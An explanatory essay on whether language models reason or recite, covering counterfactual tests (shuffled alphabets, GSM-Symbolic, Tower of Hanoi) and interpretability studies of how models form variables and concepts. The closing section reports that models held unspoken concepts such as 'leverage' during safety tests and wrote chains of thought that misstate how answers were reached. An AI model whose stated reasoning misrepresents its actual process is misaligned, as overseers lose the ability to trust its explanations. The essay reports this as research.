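In ordinary arithmetic, 25 + 36 = 61. In base 9, people carry at nine instead of ten. In the units column, 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over, so they write 2, carry 1 and get 62. Anyone who understands carrying can do this after a short explanation, though more slowly than usual. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) called problems like this counterfactual tasks, because they change a condition people normally take for granted. It tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time. The models beat random guessing on most of the tasks, but part of their ability depended on the usual conditions.

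A lower score doesn't prove that the model lacks the rule, since the altered problem may be harder. The model may also have misunderstood the change, so testers should first ask it an easy question about the new setting. Even then, different things may be hard for people and for models, and most of the disputes below stem from this possibility.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Letter-string analogies like Mitchell's puzzle about abc and abd are easy to alter in this way. The second problem below uses a shuffled alphabet from one of the studies.

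```
Usual alphabet:     abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz
                    a b c d  ->  a b c e
                    i j k l  ->  ?            (i j k m)

Shuffled alphabet:  xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse
                    x y l k  ->  x y l w
                    t n j r  ->  ?            (t n j q)
```

Both times, the rule is to replace the last letter with the one that follows it in the alphabet. In the shuffled alphabet q follows r, so the answer is t n j q. A solver who reverted to the usual order would write t n j s.

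The dispute began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu published formally in 2023. They gave letter-string problems in the usual alphabet to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students'. If the students had got half the problems right, GPT-3 would have got about 64 per cent. Some problems required further generalisation, for instance from letters to numbers or from single letters to pairs. Each extra generalisation roughly halved GPT-3's odds of success and cut the students' odds by about a third.

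Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that websites discuss problems of this kind, so GPT-3 might have trained on them. They gave GPT-3 and 121 students at the University of Washington problems in the shuffled alphabet, with steps of two letters instead of one. The students did consistently well. GPT-3 scored under 10 per cent on four of the six problem types. It did about as well as before only on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting, which require only letters already in the string.

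Hodel and West changed the alphabet and the step size together. GPT-3 also did worse with steps of two letters in the usual alphabet, so shuffling wasn't the only cause of its lower accuracy. To check that GPT-3 could handle the shuffled alphabet, they gave it problems with steps of one letter. It kept at least 30 per cent of its usual accuracy on all but one type of problem, which is weak evidence that it understood the change.

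Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more careful test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and others entirely from symbols such as punctuation marks. They also tested variants of the digit matrix, a puzzle that Webb, Holyoak and Lu had invented for their study. The rows of a simple digit matrix might be 2 2 2, 5 5 5, and 6 6 followed by a blank. Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random position or replaced the digits with symbols. The letter-string figures below are averages over all the alphabets, including the usual one.

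| Accuracy (per cent) | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest kind | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| Letter strings, three extra generalisations | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |
| Digit matrices, original | 71.5 | not tested | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Digit matrices, blank moved | 77.1 | not tested | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70.4 | not tested | 79.0 | 79.2 |

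On the simplest letter strings, people did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models did worse in the altered ones, especially those made of symbols. GPT-4 often failed to use the next letter of an altered alphabet in an analogy, even though it could identify that letter when asked directly. It was always right about which letter came next, and right at least 97 per cent of the time about which came before.

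People were less reliable on harder problems. With three extra generalisations they got only about a quarter right, and with just one their accuracy fell substantially in the symbol alphabets. In these tests, people applied an abstract rule equally well across settings only when the rule was simple.

### Did GPT-4 fail at analogy or at counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because a model has to work out each letter's position in the list. LLMs were known to count badly, they said, so they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It typically converted the letters to their positions in the shuffled alphabet (t n j r became 9 10 11 12), found the pattern in the numbers, and converted the result back into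 letters. This version did about as well as roughly 200 human participants, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Its performance was almost the same on a new alphabet the researchers made up, so it can't have memorised the answers.

Lewis and Mitchell answered that nobody needs to know that r is the twelfth letter to see that q comes after it. GPT-4's near-perfect answers about neighbouring letters support this, at least for steps of one letter. Lewis and Mitchell added that letter strings were supposed to test analogy without arithmetic, so solving them with numbers defeats the purpose. This second objection matters for a theory of how people think, but much less for estimating what a machine can do.

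Webb and colleagues also told the version without code to give only its answer, but let the version with code work through each problem at length. The improvement could therefore have come from code, from room to write out steps, or from both. Lewis and Mitchell also asked for immediate answers and left reasoning models for later work. Their results are good evidence about what the GPT models of 2022 and 2023 could do without working through a problem first, but weak evidence about models that do.

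GPT-4 still failed many problems when it could run code. Judging from the published error counts, it solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two. On one type of problem with steps of two, it got nine out of ten wrong because it assumed a step of one and didn't run code to check.

Some of these wrong answers were reasonable. In one problem, for example, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Applied to h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. Of the 50 errors GPT-4 made with code, 23 followed a valid alternative rule. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports a similar share, 38.59 per cent, among people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's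 data.

The effect of moving the blank is harder for Webb and colleagues to explain. They had offered the digit matrices as their best example of a task GPT-3 could not have seen, and solving them doesn't involve counting along an alphabet. GPT-4 also correctly located the blank in all nine trials of a simple check. Yet its accuracy fell by about 33 percentage points when the blank moved, and hardly changed when symbols replaced the digits. It had apparently learned to ignore what the cells contained but not where the blank was, so it had part of the abstraction a person would have.

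Later tests suggest that reasoning models cope better. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini 100 similar matrix problems and widened the range of numbers from 10 to 1,000. o1's overall accuracy fell from 88 to 86 per cent and o3-mini's from 86.6 to 81. Accuracy fell more on the rules that required arithmetic, where o3-mini went from 81.4 to 60.8 per cent. Models that don't reason before answering still had trouble with new alphabets. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, did worse the more an alphabet departed from the usual one. Models of the same generation also differed. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* reports that Claude 3 matched people on a related task that used the meanings of words, while GPT-4 and the largest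 Llama did not.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests, reports a simpler failure. Some models that were asked to sort words by a new alphabetical order stated that order correctly but then used the English one. People make similar mistakes. A Parisian visiting London may know that cars drive on the left and still look the wrong way before crossing, because the old habit is strong even though they have learned the rule.

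### School arithmetic with new numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to school mathematics. The researchers, most of them at Apple, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of about 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, then tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. Changing the names had a small effect on most models, and changing the numbers had a larger one. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the variants. The scores of some models, including GPT-4o, hardly dropped.

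Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models tried to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason logically. They also noted that each model's scores varied across the 50 sets of variants. Google's small Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, a gap they thought would be surprising in a pupil who understood the mathematics.

The spread in scores is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of getting any question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and luck alone will put its best score on 50 such sets about 18 points above its worst. A pupil who usually gets 80 per cent would vary in the same way. The spread mostly comes from the models making some mistakes, which their average scores had already shown.

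The drop in scores from original to altered problems is also less general than it seemed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez repeated the test on 20 of the open-weight models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), using a statistical method that does not treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent questions. The change in score was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. They also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not increase significantly. When they controlled for the size of the numbers, the effect disappeared in four of the eight models.

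This explains how most of the 25 models could score lower on the variants without any of them having memorised the originals. They all answered the same questions, so anything that made the variants slightly harder would lower nearly all the scores. But 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop, so a non-significant result doesn't prove there was none. For two of the eight models, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except that the models were repeating learned patterns. Another of the eight, Microsoft's phi-2, stopped showing the effect when it could write a program and have a computer do the arithmetic.

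Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A longer version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. Another adds a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10, which brings it to $18. The models' accuracy fell faster with each addition. These changes alter the problem itself, so even a solver with perfect understanding has more chances to make a mistake, and most people would probably do worse too.

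### The smaller kiwis

In its best-known experiment, *GSM-Symbolic* added clauses to math problems that seem relevant but aren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

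Clauses like this lowered the scores of every model tested, by over 65 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the original results for GPT-4o, which fell from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent. It also reports a March 2026 retest of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its irrelevant clauses, so Opus wrote 945 new ones for the retest. The models' scores fell by almost the same amount as in 2024.

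But many of the new clauses were arguably relevant. In one, officials later reviewed three of a basketball player's shots and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant, such as the remark that four boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls. On those 117, the models' scores fell by only 0 to 2 percentage points, which is not statistically significant.

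The post presents this as evidence that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models. It may support the stronger conclusion that GPT-4o's large drop in 2024 came partly from assuming that an irrelevant remark mattered. GPT-4o was one of the models in the original study, and it too coped with clauses that were clearly irrelevant. People also make this assumption, since speakers don't usually mention that some kiwis are small unless it matters.

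But filtering out the doubtful clauses may also have filtered out the hard ones. A second AI judge kept 36 per cent of the clauses instead of 12, though the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. No people took the test, so we don't know how many would have subtracted the small kiwis. One of the original experiments also counts against ambiguity as the explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed two models eight solved problems in which the extra remark didn't affect the right answer. That should have made the task clear, yet Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Both are small models from 2024, and the retest didn't repeat this experiment with newer ones.

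Irrelevant information has also caused errors where nothing suggested that it mattered. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) lists several studies in which irrelevant variables or documents lowered scores. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, the reasoning model o3-mini attempted logic puzzles in which clues determine how to fill in a grid. When the puzzles included distracting clues, it solved 90 per cent of the 5-by-5 grids but only about 55 per cent of the 7-by-7 grids. Without distracting clues, it solved 74 per cent of the 8-by-8 grids, so the distractions apparently lowered its score more than the extra size did.

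### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, another team at Apple tested whether models that solve a small puzzle can also solve a larger one of the same kind (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). They chose puzzles over the usual mathematics tests because they suspected that those tests had leaked into training data. Models had done worse on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, even though people had done better.

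One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, and Marcus cites these experiments against LLMs. The general method is short. To move a stack of discs, the solver moves all but the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, then moves the others on top of it. The method is the same for any number of discs, but each extra disc doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n discs need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three discs need 7, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767.

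The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without reasoning. They also measured o3-mini's accuracy. Models made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, reasoning helped. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model.

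Shojaee and colleagues also found that as puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise to planning.

### Output limits and an impossible river

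The clearest mistake in the study is that some of its river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that N actor-agent pairs can cross in a boat with k places only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat with three places for all the larger puzzles, so at most five pairs could cross. Scores of zero on puzzles with six or more pairs therefore don't measure the models' ability.

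Another reply concerned the length of the answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) cited a repeat of the Hanoi test in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." On this view, the model could have continued the solution but stopped to keep its answer short, and an automatic marker counted the answer as a failure.

By a rough calculation, the token limit would make very large towers impossible but wouldn't explain failures on smaller ones. Suppose a move takes ten tokens to write, and the model writes the whole solution twice, once in its chain of thought and once in its answer. Eleven discs then need about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000 limit, and twelve need about 82,000, which doesn't. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a limit of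 30,000 tokens, which no answer reached, and concluded that the limit was not the main cause of failure.

That retest ruled out the token limit as an explanation, but not a tendency to avoid long answers. A model trained to give reasonably short answers might stop early however many tokens it had left, which would also explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* offers another explanation for the same behaviour, that the models had in effect recognised that they couldn't finish. We can't tell from the length of the answers which explanation is right.

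Neither reply explains the collapse on solvable puzzles whose solutions fitted within the limit. The remaining finding is that reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions in one attempt.

### Missing the rule or slipping on the way

Failing at long solutions needn't mean lacking the rule. Someone who understands long multiplication perfectly will still probably make a mistake when multiplying two 40-digit numbers by hand. If a solver gets each move right with probability p, independently, then its chance of a faultless solution is:

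chance of success = p^(number of moves)

The table applies this to the Tower of Hanoi, assuming that any wrong move ruins the attempt.

| Discs | Moves | Success if 99 per cent of moves are right | Success if 99.9 per cent of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

A solver that gets one move in a hundred wrong is nearly perfect with three discs but almost certain to fail with ten. Its error rate per move stays the same, though a graph of its success rate would appear to show a sudden loss of ability. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar model of compounding errors for the same four puzzles. It argues that three things limit what the sequence models it studies can learn: how fast solutions lengthen, how many moves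 are possible, and how local the effects of each move are. Solution length grows at very different rates across the puzzles. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, while swapping ten red checkers with ten blue ones needs 120, and the number of moves needed to rearrange blocks is roughly proportional to the number of blocks.

Apple's researchers also gave the models an explicit algorithm, and took the lack of improvement as a sign of weak reasoning. The result fits this account too, because if the models already had the rule but failed to carry it out, we'd expect the algorithm to make little difference.

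But independent slips don't explain why models wrote less as puzzles grew, or why they performed so inconsistently across the four puzzles. When a model failed, it also often settled on a wrong answer early and used its remaining tokens on it. A careful person who noticed an illegal move would go back. So the models of early 2025 were poor at catching their own mistakes. This matters more than the slips do, because a worker who corrects mistakes can still finish a long job.

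People also depend on feedback and aids for long tasks. Anyone playing the Tower of Hanoi can see the discs, but Apple's test required models to list every move without seeing a board. Few people could dictate 1,023 moves that way without losing their place. GPT-6 Astra later completed nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games, which also require long series of moves, but a player in those games sees the result of each move before choosing the next. Its success therefore doesn't show that it could write out a thousand moves unaided.

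### Failures in newer reasoning models

Some failures from 2026 are harder to explain as slips. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested reasoning models on problems that consist of a long list of logical conditions. Shuffling the conditions significantly lowered the models' scores, even though the order does not affect the answer.

In another version, the researchers doubled a list of 50 conditions by adding a copy with different names. Anyone who noticed that the two halves had the same structure could have reused the work from the first. The doubled list was about as hard for the models as 100 conditions that were all different, and their chains of thought rarely mentioned the repetition. This looks more like a failure of abstraction, since spotting the shortcut requires ignoring the names and seeing the shared pattern. But the models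 had not been told to look for a pattern, and people reading 100 conditions might miss it too, particularly when the two copies were mixed together.

GPT-5.2 also scored lower on ARC puzzles when they used symbols instead of digits, even though the rules were the same. Its score fell much less than GPT-3's did on shuffled alphabets, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. Such changes no longer make the best models fail, but they can still make them less accurate.

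The cause of a failure matters to forecasters because different failures have different remedies. A model that knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi can write a short program to carry it out, as GPT-4 did with the shuffled alphabet, and a harness can check each step for errors. Errors in long calculations are therefore a poor reason to expect lasting limits on what AI can do. A calculator is less help to a model that subtracts the small kiwis or overlooks a shared pattern, because the mistake comes before the calculation. Mistakes of that kind could remain a problem in office work, where requests are full of irrelevant remarks and the rules are unwritten, even after long calculations become reliable.

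## What goes on inside the models

Researchers often can't tell from a model's answers whether it lacked a rule or had the rule but misapplied it. Sometimes they can look inside the model instead. Anyone with the weights can record every number the network computes while it answers, change some of those numbers and run it again. The difficult part is working out what the numbers represent.

### Finding a pattern and changing it

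A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Researchers look for a pattern of activations that tracks an idea, such as one that appears whenever a text is about Texas. They then change only that pattern and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

The intervention is essential because a pattern can track an idea without affecting the answer. A speedometer tracks a car's speed, but moving the needle by hand doesn't make the car go faster. The clusters that Mondorf and colleagues found in Qwen3.5-27B could also track ideas without affecting the model's answers.

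### Variables in an A B A sequence

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to study how LLMs infer a simple rule. (One of the team, Taylor Webb, had earlier defended GPT-3's ability to solve analogies.) In a typical problem, Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 70B receives two complete examples and has to finish a third:

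```
Example 1      iac      ilege    iac
Example 2      ptest    yi       ptest
Unfinished     ks       ixe      ?
```

The rule here is that the third item repeats the first (A B A), so the answer is ks. In other problems, the third item repeats the second (A B B). Because the items are random tokens, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Llama got 95 per cent of the problems right. In 1999 Marcus and others studied this kind of rule learning in seven-month-old babies, as part of the argument that human minds work with symbols.

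The team traced Llama's answers to three groups of attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token's position in the text to another's.

Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, turn tokens into variables. At the second iac, they compare the token with the earlier ones in its example and find that it matches the first. They pass on a label that mainly records the position of the match, with little about which token it was. The second ptest also matches the first item in its example, so it gets much the same label. This label serves as the A in the pattern A B A, where A can stand for any token.

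In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads complete the pattern. At the end of the prompt, they draw on the third place in each of the two finished examples. Both places hold the variable A, so the heads predict A for the missing item. At this stage the model has computed something like "same as the first item", but not yet the token ks. Retrieval heads in the later layers then use A as a pointer to the first item of the unfinished example and copy that item's token.

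*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a simpler copying mechanism that researchers already knew of, the ordinary induction head. If a text runs "A B C A B", where the letters are actual tokens, the mechanism finds what followed B last time and predicts C. It couldn't complete ks ixe by itself, because neither token appears in the earlier examples. Llama also uses largely different heads for ordinary and symbolic induction. Across all its heads, the scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.11.

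### Swapping one rule for another

To test this account, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts like these:

```
Prompt 1 (A B A)    iac ilege iac    ptest yi ptest    ks ixe    answer: ks
Prompt 2 (A B B)    ilege iac iac    yi ptest ptest    ixe ks    answer: ks
```

Both prompts have the same answer, and the third item of each example is the same token in both. The researchers recorded what the heads produced at those third items in prompt 2, and inserted it while the model was processing prompt 1. If the heads carried only tokens, nothing should change, since the tokens are identical. If they carried variables, the model should switch to A B B and complete ks ixe with ixe. The researchers measured the effect like this:

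score = (preference for ixe over ks after the swap) − (preference for ixe over ks before it)

The preference is the difference between the raw scores the model gives the two tokens before it converts those scores to probabilities. Suppose the model gives ks 9 and ixe 4 before the swap, then ks 7 and ixe 8 afterwards. The preference for ixe rises from −5 to 1, so the score is 6.

Positive scores appeared where the account predicted them. Swaps at the third items had an effect in the early layers, and swaps at the end of the prompt had an effect in the middle layers. For the retrieval heads, the team kept the rule the same and exchanged only the last two tokens, and the effect appeared in the later layers. But the score measures how far the model's preference moves, not how often its answer changes.

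The team also switched heads off, starting with the highest scorers, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers, or heads chosen at random, they had to remove nearly all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same effect. Llama therefore depends on the high-scoring heads for this task, although those heads may well have other functions too.

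### How abstract the variables are

The researchers trained a simple decoder to tell from the heads' outputs whether the rule was A B A or A B B. It was over 98 per cent accurate on tokens that weren't in its training data, so part of the output doesn't depend on the particular tokens. But the outputs also contained traces of those tokens. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably implements only an approximate version of the three stages, and suggested that the traces might explain why LLMs reason better about some subjects than others. The traces might also help explain why GPT-5.2 did worse on ARC puzzles with unfamiliar symbols, though nobody has tested this. People also reason better about some subjects than others, so imperfect variables don't distinguish LLMs from people.

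The team looked for the same mechanism in 12 more open-weight models. The nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, including the Llama model the team studied first, solved nearly all the problems when given ten examples, and all nine had the three kinds of head. The four versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, did badly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. We'd expect this pattern if the heads matter, but GPT-2 is also smaller than the other models and was trained on different data.

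The models went through the same three stages on letter-string analogies and on verbal analogies, such as pairs of opposites. The heads used for the A B A problems overlapped a good deal with those used for the letter strings, but much less with those used for the verbal analogies. So the models seem to carry out a common strategy in several places, rather than in a single "abstraction module" that a developer could improve once for every task.

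These problems are very easy for current models, and the main relation in the A B A task is sameness. The experiments are good evidence that LLMs can form and use variables, which many people had doubted. They reveal little about how a model handles a rule with many parts, or whether it could form a concept nobody has had before.

### Same score, different mechanism

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) examines what kind of training leads a network to develop variables. Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on A B A and A B B sequences, with one example in each prompt instead of two. To test for variables, they computed the average activation at the third item for each rule. They then subtracted the average for a prompt's rule from the network's activation and added the average for the other rule. The flip rate is the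 share of prompts on which the network then gave the answer for the opposite rule. A high rate suggests that the network represents the rule separately from the tokens and uses that representation.

In one experiment, the researchers made a shortcut available. Suppose that in training A is always a fruit and B is always a tool, so a typical example is "apple hammer apple". A network could learn to copy the first item whenever a fruit is in third place, without comparing the third item with the first. (The fruits and tools are an illustration. The actual tokens had no meaning.) The flip rate was 98 per cent when no tokens were tied to a role in this way and almost zero when every token was, yet even then accuracy on ordinary test problems stayed close to perfect.

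Two networks could therefore have the same test score and work quite differently inside. Li and Webb revealed the difference by reversing the roles, so that tools appeared as A and fruit as B. Networks trained on only 100 different tokens, all tied to roles, failed this test, while those with a larger vocabulary passed it, even when every token had been tied to a role in training.

More varied training data generally produced higher flip rates. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the rate was 5 per cent for two rules and 95 per cent for ten. It was also close to 100 per cent for vocabularies of 500 tokens or more. Some networks with small vocabularies first solved the problems by a statistical method and developed variables only long after their accuracy had levelled off, so test scores would not have shown the change.

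The type of network mattered much less. Even a plain network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100 per cent. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that a network becomes systematic only by implementing a symbol system, and these results fit that claim quite well. But the results also suggest that varied training can be enough to produce a symbol system, without a designer building it in.

Applying these findings directly to LLMs would be risky. Li and Webb's networks had under 100 million weights, compared with Llama's 70 billion, and were trained on a single artificial task. They developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule to the new tokens differently, without symbolic induction or retrieval heads. If the findings do apply to LLMs, a model might learn real rules in fields with varied training data and shortcuts in fields where the data are all alike, and its scores on familiar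 tests wouldn't show which it had learned.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, handles requests more typical of chatbot use than random tokens. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of Haiku using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled each feature by reading the texts that activated it.

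In one case, Haiku had to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin", which it could have done by remembering a similar sentence, but its features suggested that it took two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

The researchers checked this in Haiku, since the imitation might have worked differently. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku gave the capitals of other states. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Haiku could get that answer through a general step from a state to its capital, but not from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The step also worked for some places that aren't American states, but the researchers sometimes had to activate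 those places' features more strongly, which suggests that the step works best for states.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps. So an LLM can both reason and remember, even when it is completing a single sentence. It may answer a familiar question correctly either way, but we can't assume that its reasoning will be strong enough to answer an unfamiliar one.

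"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also describes planning in rhyming verse. When the first line ended in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, and changing these features changed the second line's ending. A model can therefore plan ahead even though it produces one token at a time. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, so they show that these mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

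### Ideas shared between languages

If a model has a concept of largeness, and not just habits for the English word "large", some of the same circuits should be active in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues also tested Haiku for this, and Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a causal test in which researchers identified neurons active in several languages and neurons active in only one. Switching off the shared neurons did disproportionately more harm, and the proportion of shared neurons rose from one generation of models to the next. The survey concludes that these neurons support abstract thought. They may, but neurons active in every language might also do basic jobs, such as tracking position in a sentence,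 and switching those off would be just as harmful. Replacing one concept with another and getting the right new answer, as with Texas and California, is more convincing because general damage to a model wouldn't produce "Sacramento".

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, another Anthropic team reported a way to list some of the concepts a model is using but hasn't written down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a slight change in the activations would change the last layer, from which the model's next token comes, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

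lens = average of (change in the last layer ÷ change in this layer)

The lens takes the activations at some point in a text and lists the words they tend to make the model produce, immediately or later. An activation might lead to a word in one prompt for some accidental reason, so the lens averages across prompts. A word that is still prominent after averaging reflects the model's more general tendency to use it.

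When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, its answer contained only the count. Inside the model, the lens detected "halfway" and "done", though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. "Halfway" is an abstraction because it applies equally to counting, reading a book and crossing a desert.

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the representations that the lens identifies. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it did worse at more complex internal reasoning. Any damage may impair complex reasoning first, so this result alone doesn't prove that the model reasons with these concepts. The team found further support when they trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and removing the new representations largely undid the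 improvement. The concepts the model would have used to explain itself were apparently influencing its behaviour.

In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. The main results come from a company studying its own models, although *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open-weight one. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), questioned one of the researchers while the report was still being revised, and some of the revisions responded to their questions. "Global workspace" is a term from a theory of consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

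### Whether the chain of thought is the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their steps, which appears to make it much easier to see how they work. This chain of thought could help a model reach its answer without accurately describing how the model got there, and the evidence that it helps is much better than the evidence that it's accurate.

Gurnee and colleagues found concepts such as "leverage" and "panic" inside models during safety tests, even when the output didn't mention them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the Alignment Forum's page on the Haiku research, describes a mathematical example in which Claude chose the final number first and then worked out steps leading to it, although a reader would think the steps came first.

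Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports several experiments on chains of thought. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. A model trained only on correct chains still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a right answer. In a 2024 study from New York University, strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain.

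The dots are strong evidence against treating the words in a chain as the reasoning itself, but they also suggest why a chain helps. An LLM performs a fixed number of layers of calculation for each token, so more tokens give it more calculation before it has to answer. Later tokens can also use the activations at earlier ones, even when the earlier ones are only dots, and a chain with real content can store intermediate results. This would explain why reasoning models do so much better on ARC puzzles than models that answer at once, even though their chains aren't always accurate.

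In another 2025 study, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps in open-weight models' chains of thought had minimal effect on their answers to mathematical questions. Removing half the steps hardly lowered the models' scores. But a step can be worthwhile without changing the answer, just as adding up a bill a second time is a useful check even if the total stays the same.

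Kambhampati thinks reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On his view, the chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory, and the exact words hardly matter. This may describe much of what models do, but it is harder to apply to ks and ixe, since the model has probably never encountered that sequence. It could have retrieved other sequences with the same structure, but matching by structure while ignoring the particular tokens is already a form of abstraction.

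Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would". He also dismissed Apple's results as the product of a training quirk that OpenAI's models haven't had since GPT-5.5. He may be right that the newest models are better, and several of the critics agreed that findings from small open-weight models may not apply to them. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI released the reasoning behind a well-known mathematical result as a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help.

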